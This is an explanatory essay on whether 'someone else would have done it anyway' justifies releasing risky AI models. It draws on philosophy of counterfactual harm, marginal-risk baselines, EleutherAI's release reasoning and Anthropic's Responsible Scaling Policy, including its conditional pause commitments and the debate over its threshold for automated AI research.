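# "Someone else would have done it anyway": inevitability and counterfactual impact in decisions to release AI

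## What "someone else would have done it" claims

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told The New York Times that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself "with the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Prakash, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, 2023).

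Hinton was looking back, but AI companies reason the same way about decisions they have yet to make. When they defend training or releasing a system they consider risky, they argue that a rival is close behind, so if they held back they would lose their position and the world would be no safer. Scientists have said much the same about nuclear weapons and research on dangerous viruses. The excuse combines several predictions about other people with one moral principle, and a person can accept some of these while rejecting the rest.

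### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Another actor would do it.
2. That actor would do it soon.
3. That actor would do it no more safely.
4. One's own release does not speed other actors up.
5. An act that makes no difference to the outcome is permissible.

If all five are true, the release is permissible. If any is false, the conclusion does not follow, though the release may still be defensible on other grounds, such as its benefits.

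Suppose a company, Alder, has a model that can find exploitable flaws in hospital software. Alder plans to publish the model for anyone to download, and says that its competitor Birch would do the same. If Birch has no such model and no plan to train one, Alder's release will expose hospitals to attacks they would otherwise have escaped. If Birch will publish its own model in two years, the hospitals lose two years in which they could have repaired their software. If Birch will release its model next month, but as a service that it monitors and from which it can bar attackers, Alder's version is much more dangerous. Even if Birch will publish an equally unguarded model next month whatever Alder does, Birch and several smaller firms may learn a new training method from Alder's release and produce their next, stronger models a year earlier. This is an acceleration effect, which is how much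 sooner rivals reach a capability because of one's own release.

Suppose everything Alder says about Birch is true: Birch's model is ready for release tomorrow, Birch has nothing to learn from Alder, and attackers will hit the same hospitals either way. One can still think it wrong for Alder to give the attackers the tool, just as one can think it wrong to buy stolen goods that someone else would otherwise buy. To conclude that the release is permissible because it makes no difference, Alder needs a moral premise, which evidence about rivals can't supply.

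Real developers also have to guess what others would do. If Alder thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Birch would cause the same harm anyway, then by its own estimate Alder is still adding 30 percent of that harm in expectation.

Hinton has since offered another defence, which is easy to confuse with the claim that someone else would have done it. Sun (2025) reported that he feels no guilt because, when he did the work, he expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". This defence depends on what he knew, not on what others would have done, so a company that publishes warnings about its own products cannot use it.

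### Some day, soon, and in this form

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that the capability will exist some day, that it will exist soon, or that this release, in this form, will happen anyway. They can easily shift from one claim to another because the first is the easiest to believe, but a developer usually needs the third to justify releasing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made three such claims together in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", that if one company did not build it others would do so "nearly as fast", and that substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". The first claim is a form of technological determinism, the belief that inventions arrive regardless of who works on them, and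 it would be true even if powerful AI took another century. The second is about a handful of competitors over a few years, so the invention of the transistor is no evidence for it.

Eight months later, Amodei wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on safety. Yet in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still held that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". These views are compatible only because someone can be sure that powerful AI is coming and still think people can choose when. However, the January essay had already allowed for "a slight moderation" in pace if democracies kept advanced chips from autocracies, and the September plan relied mostly on companies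 and governments slowing down together.

Likewise, even if a release is inevitable, its form may not be. In October 2024, after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton told The Globe and Mail that AI would do so much good in areas like health care that its development was "never going to be stopped", as quoted in the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. Two months later, in the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called it "crazy" that developers were releasing the weights of large models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once they are released, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. So Hinton thought that AI development was unstoppable but that releasing the weights was a mistake developers could avoid.

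Lawmakers also fail to keep these claims separate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, describes a "logic of inevitability" among the participants. Its example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." His forecast may well have been sound, but he sat in the body that could have legislated a pause, so his prediction was partly a decision about whether one would happen.

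### Counterfactuals, baselines and marginal risk

The counterfactual impact of a release is the difference between what happens if the developer goes ahead and what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Nobody can observe the second scenario, called the counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it from what rivals were building at the time and how they had behaved before.

Replaceability is the degree to which another agent would do the same thing if this one did not. It depends a good deal on how many others work in the field. In *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, an online discussion of Hinton's departure, one participant objected that Hinton was among the few people who could not say that someone else would have done it. Hinton's own memories lend this some support. He recalled in the Nobel interview that almost everybody in computer science had dismissed neural networks and that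 journals had refused to publish work on them. When most researchers avoid a field, it has few potential replacements. Hinton also said that neither he nor his collaborator Terry Sejnowski would have had the theory of Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, without the other.

All this concerns how soon someone else would have done the work, and has little bearing on whether anyone would have. Hinton seems to think the timing mattered. In December 2024 he said his work "might have been unfortunate", in that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is coming faster than he had expected, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). His work could have hastened superintelligence only if no one else would have finished it just as early.

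Analysts usually describe the danger of a particular model in terms of marginal risk, the risk that its release adds to what existing or expected alternatives already pose. The situation they compare the release with is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the answer. Suppose that the yearly chance of a serious attack on a hospital is 2 percent without language models and 3 percent with the models and tools already in circulation. It rises to 3.5 percent if Alder releases its model, or to 3.4 percent if Alder holds back and Birch releases later in the year. Alder's model then adds 1.5 percentage points compared with a world without language models, 0.5 compared with the models and tools already in circulation, and 0.1 compared with Birch's later release. Each figure is correct for its baseline.

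Published methods use different baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be if no one used language models, and counts everything the models add as marginal. It notes that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) compares a new open model with existing tools and proprietary models. By that standard, a release that only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get adds very little risk, but the framework warns that most current evaluations don't make the comparison systematically.

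The excuse that "someone else would have done it" depends on what rivals are going to do, so the matching baseline is the expected future without the release, which differs somewhat from both baselines above. It is the hardest of the three to check, and the developer making the estimate has an interest in the result. A baseline of existing tools is easier to test, but it rises with every release, so ten developers in a row could each truthfully report adding half a percentage point when together they had added five.

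Even a comparison that is fair on the day of release can become outdated. The framework uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If users can get around such a model's safeguards, its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further training by users can also weaken the safeguards. The framework therefore recommends that developers repeat the tests after any material change, including a change in how they release the model.

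### What a developer can choose

A decision about releasing a model involves more than whether to release it. At the first of the Senate hearings, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contrasted building a very powerful system "in secret" and "dropping it on the world all at once" with giving the public time to come to grips with the technology. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* calls this a false dichotomy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) uses the same phrase for the choice between open and closed models. It draws on a scale from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). The scale runs from fully closed systems to fully open ones, whose developers publish the code and training data along with the weights. Five choices matter in most decisions about a risky model.

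| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff and systems | Everything about outside access |
| Selected users | Testers or customers it has picked | It can widen, narrow or end access |
| Hosted access | Anyone its service accepts | It can monitor use, update the model or withdraw it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
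| Delay | Nobody, or nobody new, for now | All the other choices stay open |

Developers often combine these forms of release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a staged release in which a developer first gives a small group hosted access, where it can update or shut down every instance if problems appear, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Solaiman recounts that OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, putting out four versions of increasing size over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Stability AI began in a similar way in 2022, offering hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, which shows that a developer controls the form of release only while it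 keeps the weights secure.

A developer can delay a model at several points. In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). The following month, the company put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also introduced a 14-day wait before using any new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Limiting a model to internal use is also a choice with consequences, because the model can still help build its successor.

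Each of these choices has its own counterfactual. If Birch is about to offer its hospital model as a monitored service, Alder can cite that to defend offering a monitored service, but not to defend releasing open weights. If Birch is about to publish weights, Alder still decides whether attackers get open weights a month sooner. Birch's choice may also depend on the law. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for instance, proposes that regulators rather than developers should administer levels of access, based on each user's purpose. Because the excuse doesn't define "it", a developer can defend something narrow that it is doing this week by pointing to something much broader that rivals are sure to do, such as building powerful AI.

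### Four positions

People who agree on all these distinctions still disagree about when the defence succeeds. Some hold that an act is not wrong if it makes no difference to the outcome, so the defence succeeds whenever rivals really would have done the same thing. Others, including Amodei, think careful developers should build AI because others will, since having a careful company among the leaders can make AI less dangerous overall. A third view rejects both positions and holds that each agent is responsible for what it does, whatever someone else would have done in its place. Some critics also argue that developers create the race they use to justify their releases, because those releases make rivals hurry.

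## The view that an act making no difference does no wrong

Developers who say that a rival would have done the same can draw on the counterfactual comparative account of harm, a widely held view on which harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. As Hanna (2015) states the account in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of the event. The closest possible world is the one most like ours apart from the event's absence. "Overall" means that benefits count against losses, so a painful operation that saves a patient's life is not overall harmful.

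Alder, the imaginary company, releases a model that finds flaws in hospital software. The release harms a hospital to the extent that the hospital fares worse than it would have if Alder had not released the model. If Birch would have published an identical model on the same morning, the hospital would have fared just as badly without Alder's release, so the release does it no harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, then have no ground for calling the release wrong.

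The same definition leads to sensible choices about doing good. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that four people are about to rescue a hundred miners. A fifth person could join them and claim credit for a fifth of the lives saved, or 20, but then ten people elsewhere whom only she could have saved would die. She should obviously save the ten. Parfit concludes that an act benefits people only if they would have been worse off had the agent acted differently, and he defines harm in the same way. If the fifth rescuer deserves no credit for lives that others would have saved, it seems inconsistent to blame Alder for attacks that Birch would have made possible.

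### Glover's chemist and the hundred bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Most people would reject this excuse from a killer, but Glover thought the argument very hard to refute for anyone who judges decisions by their consequences.

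He separated the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. People often make the first claim mistakenly, because they compare the act's effect with the size of the whole problem. A donation that saves one life has no visible effect on world hunger, but saving that life is worth as much as saving one anywhere else.

Sometimes an act's effect on each person is tiny. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit leaves satisfied that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers have lost their lunch again. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it. By this principle,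 a developer can't excuse its contribution to widespread AI-written fraud by saying that no victim would notice the difference its model makes.

The principle applies to harms that grow by degrees. An election, by contrast, has what Glover calls an absolute threshold, because votes beyond the number needed to win don't change the result. A voter who knew how everyone else would vote could often be sure that her vote would change nothing.

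The chemist likewise says that he makes no difference at all. People often answer such excuses by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, replies that the question must describe the act fully. The chemist is taking a job that an equally qualified colleague would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did so, the outcome would be the same.

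Glover thought side effects were a better objection. By taking the job, the chemist gives up the chance to do useful research, which the other applicants may care less about. His acceptance also makes weapons work more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgement, and if he later campaigns against it he will look like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle might change a few minds, which can lead more people to change theirs. Glover calls these processes spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, in which falling confidence leads more people to stop buying.

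But side effects don't always settle the matter. Glover describes an obscure chemist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. He concludes that in such a case one should accept the excuse rather than look for an absolute prohibition, though he adds that it might be better not to publicise this. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), teaching notes on the paper, explains the worry: "People would rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior". A leading AI company is unlike the obscure chemist because its competitors study what it releases and may copy it.

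### Jobs that someone else would take

The philosopher William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He describes Sophie, a graduate who can either work for a charity or take a lucrative job and give away most of her pay. At the charity she might save ten lives a week, but if the next-best applicant would save nine, she saves only one more by taking the post. Her donations are much harder to replace, because whoever took the lucrative job instead would probably give little.

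MacAskill then supposes that Sophie's best-paid option is engineering for a petrochemical company. If she refuses, the company will hire someone else and emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations. MacAskill argues that even the people most at risk from climate change would want her to take it if they knew the facts. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

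MacAskill excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing from the argument, because the moral reasons against them are much stronger and because they could discredit the idea of earning money to give away. Contract killers are replaceable too, so even he did not think replaceability alone was enough. He also recognised that a replacement might harm different people. A financial trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades from the person who would otherwise have her job, so some people lose who would have been safe. MacAskill defended the trader on the grounds that she doesn't intend the harm and that she either reduces it or does far more good with her donations. AI releases often resemble the trader's case. Alder's model and Birch's would find different flaws, so some hospitals harmed as a result of one release might have been safe if the other had happened instead.

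80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, had sometimes used replaceability as a "partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs". It moved away from this position and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The post still held that people should compare what they do with what would have happened otherwise. But it argued that this comparison only shows that their true impact is smaller than it looks, and the remaining harm can still be large. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, or may find only someone less able. The post also objected on moral grounds that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it.

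80,000 Hours also noted that the person who would have taken the job can work elsewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised the "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker only with her immediate replacement. The replacement leaves a post, which a third person may fill, and so on.

Suppose a weapons laboratory offers Ann a job in which she would cause 10 units of harm a year. If she declines, there is an 80 percent chance that it hires Ben, who would cause 9 units, and a 20 percent chance that it hires nobody. The expected harm if she declines is therefore 7.2 units, so on a simple comparison Ann adds 2.8 units by taking the job. But Ben already works at another weapons laboratory, where he causes 6 units. If he leaves, there is a 50 percent chance that this second laboratory replaces him with Cara, a schoolteacher who would cause 5 units, and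 a 50 percent chance that it leaves his post empty.

| Post | Expected harm if Ann accepts | Expected harm if Ann declines |
|---|---|---|
| The job Ann is offered | 10 | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 |
| Ben's present job | 6 | (0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × 0.5 × 5) = 3.2 |
| Total | 16 | 10.4 |

Ann therefore adds 5.6 units of harm, twice what the simple comparison suggests. The other 4.4 of her 10 units replace harm that others would have caused, so displacement is 44 percent. It would be 100 percent only if every employer in the chain were sure to find someone just as effective, and zero only if nobody would step in at any point. Ann's net harm can also depend on the work of people she has never heard of. If Ben were instead doing 6 units of good in vaccine research, and Cara would do 5 in his place, Ann's net harm would happen to be zero.

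AI releases set off similar chains of events. If Birch spends its engineers' time and computing power on matching a model that Alder withheld, it has less of both for its other projects, and that could help or harm the hospitals.

### EleutherAI's reasons for releasing a language model

In 2021 the volunteer group EleutherAI made the argument about a real AI release in a blog post, *Why release a large language model?*, which InfoQ (2021) attributed to Connor Leahy. According to the group's own history, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the open.

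EleutherAI estimated that over 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done "the moment the paper was published", because OpenAI's paper showed how simple such a model was to build. EleutherAI cited six other large models as examples of well-funded organisations acquiring the same capability, along with an OpenAI estimate that its lead over imitators was about six months at best. It also predicted that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would cause over 99 percent of the damage, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. Leahy told VentureBeat that the falling cost of convincing digital content was an inevitable trend that would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

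EleutherAI also expected the release to help researchers without much money, who needed access to a model's weights to study its inner workings. It wanted them to do safety research before models became truly dangerous. But it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do, and nobody could have said that others already had one.

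These reasons partly conflict. If a release gives poorly funded academics something they could not otherwise get, it gives the same thing to poorly funded fraudsters. The only groups it makes no difference to are organisations rich enough to train their own model. EleutherAI could dismiss the danger from fraudsters only by assuming that nearly all the danger came from a few actors whom nobody could stop, and the post offered no evidence for that assumption.

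EleutherAI now describes its early work as "providing access to large models when almost none were public". The group can reasonably take credit for this, but the description suggests that it was hard to replace as a publisher of open weights, even if many companies could train a similar model.

### Two assassins

Suppose two assassins are separately waiting to kill the same man. One shoots him dead, but if she had not fired, the other would have killed him a moment later. On the counterfactual account, the assassin who fired did him no overall harm, since he would have died anyway. The other assassin did nothing to him. It seems to follow that nobody harmed the murdered man. Philosophers call this the problem of pre-emption. A similar problem arises if both assassins fire at once and either bullet alone would have killed him.

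Hanna defends the account by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. He discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which a heart attack kills Batman just before a flaming cannonball would have hit him. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of his future. But Batman would have little reason to care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him, so Hanna thinks the heart attack does no overall harm unless it is the more painful death. Philosophers disagree about whether such group harms can rescue the account. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Plural harm*, argue that two leading versions of the idea are fatally flawed.

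Hanna revises the account for free choices. An angry man who chokes someone can't claim to have done his victim a favour because he would otherwise have dismembered him. Hanna argues that we should instead compare the choking with what would have happened if the man hadn't tried to hurt the victim at all. So a company can't show that a release is harmless by pointing to something worse it would have released instead.

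Parfit accepts that when two assassins both fire, neither harms the victim in the counterfactual sense, but he says that both act wrongly because together they kill the victim. In his view, the group responsible is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

He tests this with two stories. In both, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. In the first story, Y shoots the man before the poison works, and would have killed him even without it. Both X and Y are responsible, since the man would have lived only if both had acted differently. In the second story, Y kills the man only because the man is already dying and killing him is the only way to save someone else. X alone is responsible, because without the poison Y would not have killed him.

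It therefore matters whether a developer would have released its model if its rival had not. If Alder and Birch would each have published regardless, both belong to the group that exposed the hospitals, and neither can use the other as an excuse. But suppose Birch's weights are already public and Alder, which would otherwise have held back, publishes a similar model to help hospitals find their flaws. Alder then resembles the person who saves a life after someone else has given the poison. EleutherAI saw itself in much the same position, because its volunteers were copying a model that OpenAI had already described. How well the comparison fits depends on how much of the damage had already been done.

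Companies may also release models only because each expects the others to. Parfit thinks that in such cases, doing the best thing available given what others are doing may not be enough. Someone who could have persuaded the others to join in a better course should have done so.

### Small chances of making a large difference

Often nobody can tell whether a particular act will matter. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) begins with an easy case: a factory owner releases poison into a stream, and a girl dies who would otherwise have lived. Buying one chicken is a harder case, because a farm is unlikely to raise more birds in response to a single sale. Kagan, like Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross before him, multiplies the chance of an effect by its size. If farms change production in batches of 100 chickens, a buyer might have a 1 in 100 chance of triggering another batch. The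 expected effect is then one chicken, the same as if farms responded to every sale.

Parfit makes the same argument about voting. If one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an election that affects 200 million people, its expected benefit is twice what the better candidate would bring the average person. That may easily be worth the trouble of voting.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this reply fails. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), one of his points is that supply chains have buffers, and people who know about them may be confident that they are far from any threshold. If shops throw away so much unsold chicken that one purchase has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a batch of 100 chickens, the expected effect falls to a thousandth of a chicken.

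Norcross replied in 2020 that such complications do not undermine his and Kagan's calculations. *When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020) offers another answer, arguing that the best reasons for thinking that one person needn't bother are often equally good reasons for thinking the group needn't either. If so, what each person should do does not conflict with what they should do together.

Budolfson's point about buffers helps some developers. If Alder knows that Birch has finished an equivalent model and set a release date, it can reasonably put its own chance of making a difference near zero. Knowing only that the field is competitive justifies much less confidence. The size of the possible harm also matters. Parfit observes that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If releasing a model would cause a disaster that killed a million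 people, a developer that was 99 percent sure a rival would cause the same disaster anyway would still add 10,000 expected deaths by releasing it.

### Certain, prompt and equivalent

The view still holds after these tests as a claim about consequences. A release adds no harm only if the replacement is certain, arrives just as soon and is equally dangerous to the same people. The less likely, later or safer the replacement, the more harm the release adds. Even if the replacement meets every condition, so that the release makes the outcome no worse, Parfit's example of the assassins suggests that the release may still be wrong.

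The excuse also assumes there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, who argues that there is no such fact in most ordinary cases of harm. On his view, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that they would not have been. This problem seems especially likely to arise with AI releases, because a developer that doesn't publish a model's weights still has several other options, and its rivals might respond differently to each.

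The same reasoning can also favour acting. MacAskill thought that the petrochemical company might emit less with Sophie in the job than with an engineer who didn't care about the climate. Bernard Williams had earlier imagined a chemist who could take a weapons job to keep out a more zealous colleague. If Birch's model would be more dangerous than Alder's, and Alder's release would keep Birch's model off the market, by this reasoning Alder should release its own.

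## The view that careful developers should build because others will

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 on similar reasoning. They thought that others would build AI in any case, and that a careful company should take part because it could make the outcome better.

Amodei restated the argument in November 2026. He wrote that the chance of disaster from AI depends on who builds it and how, although when he entered the field in 2014 people sometimes talked as if the chance were fixed, like the odds of a dice roll. Developers choose what safeguards to put on a model, how carefully to train it, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. He concluded that a company that chose well could make the risk from AI lower than if the company had never existed. That is a claim about counterfactual impact, so it needs evidence about what other developers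 would have done without Anthropic.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls his strategy the "Race to the Top". He expects a careful company to influence the rest of the industry in three ways. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract good staff, so rivals copy those practices to compete for the same people. The company's public analyses of risk help society oversee every developer.

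Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media, and thinks people underestimate these effects because nobody directs them.

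The mechanism is plausible, but it probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy to see. A rival can publish a safety report to please job candidates, but it is much less likely to give up six months of sales to please them. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to be less careful.

He also denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. Yet he admits to "a real tension". A leading company can do more to pull others upwards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a note that the strategy still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. To justify competing for first place, a careful company therefore has to show that a leader's extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration, and not just that its own presence helps.

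Amodei gives no estimate of either. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy. He also says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, as when it held back its first Claude model in 2022. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

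### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as the first such policy from any company. Its central commitment, which the May 2025 version kept, was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Such a commitment requires unilateral restraint. If Alder had made it and its safeguards were not ready in time, it would have to stop, whatever Birch was doing.

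The promise had exceptions from the start. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly developing AI. From October 2024, Anthropic could also consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around how its own conduct should depend on what rivals do. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain from restraint but none gains much by restraining itself alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set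 the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument claims both that a pause might achieve little and that it could make the world less safe, and these claims need different evidence. Evidence that reckless rivals would carry on supports only the first. A pause could make the world less safe, as Anthropic suggests, only if the developer lost something valuable that it could not keep while paused, such as research that requires a frontier model or influence that requires a large business. A paused company could still study the models it already had, though how useful that would be depends on how quickly those models became obsolete.

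Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. They differ most for the most advanced systems. For AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations. For AI that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Its own plans at that stage include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of how its models behave, but it says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

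GovAI judged on balance that honesty about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is a particular problem for the Race to the Top, because rivals that copy Anthropic when it raises its standards may also copy it when it lowers them.

### Three commitments that depend on rivals

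An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence that triggers the commitment | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
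| Rivals have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, at a cost to Anthropic no higher than the rival's or comparable to it | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

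None of these commitments requires a delay when rivals are close and at least one is careless, which is when a developer is most likely to say that someone else would have done it. A single reckless competitor with a highly capable model releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others, because the evidence must cover all of them.

Uncertainty has the same effect. AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Without that evidence, the commitment for a leader doesn't apply. A stricter policy would require the company to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was about to catch up. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

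The length of the lead also limits any delay. Suppose Alder is eight months ahead of Birch and needs twelve months to make its model safe. Alder must hold the model back at first, but after perhaps seven months its lead is no longer significant and the duty lapses, with five months of safety work still to do. The commitment therefore requires a leader to use its lead for safety work, but not to wait until the model is safe.

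The duty to match careful rivals resembles an agreement in which each party promises to behave well if all the others do. Suppose Alder and Birch both adopt it. If both are already careful, neither can lower its standards without breaking its promise, but if neither is careful, both are keeping their promises and neither has to change. The duty can therefore preserve high standards across an industry, but something else has to create them. Anthropic's answer is that third parties should govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

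Anthropic can do more than the policy requires. In April 2026 the company added that it may pause development or deployment even where none of these commitments applies. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes hold back without being obliged to, but it can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

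### Who judges

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the assessment if the company defends going ahead largely on the grounds of marginal risk. That defence is the closest the policy comes to "someone else would have done it".

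If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on this defence, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. That matters because small additions to risk can build up over many releases.

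Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. They can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

Events in 2026 showed how much depends on judgement. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also crosses it if its AI progress is twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the best sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. If computing power and better methods together would normally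 improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means roughly an 81-fold improvement, because two years of progress fit into one.

In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. The evaluation organisation METR examined the confidential version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that these models had not crossed the threshold.

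On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reported that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the report covered a single model and the filing was partly a forecast. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed the judgement about the model and described such assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thought they usually led to good decisions.

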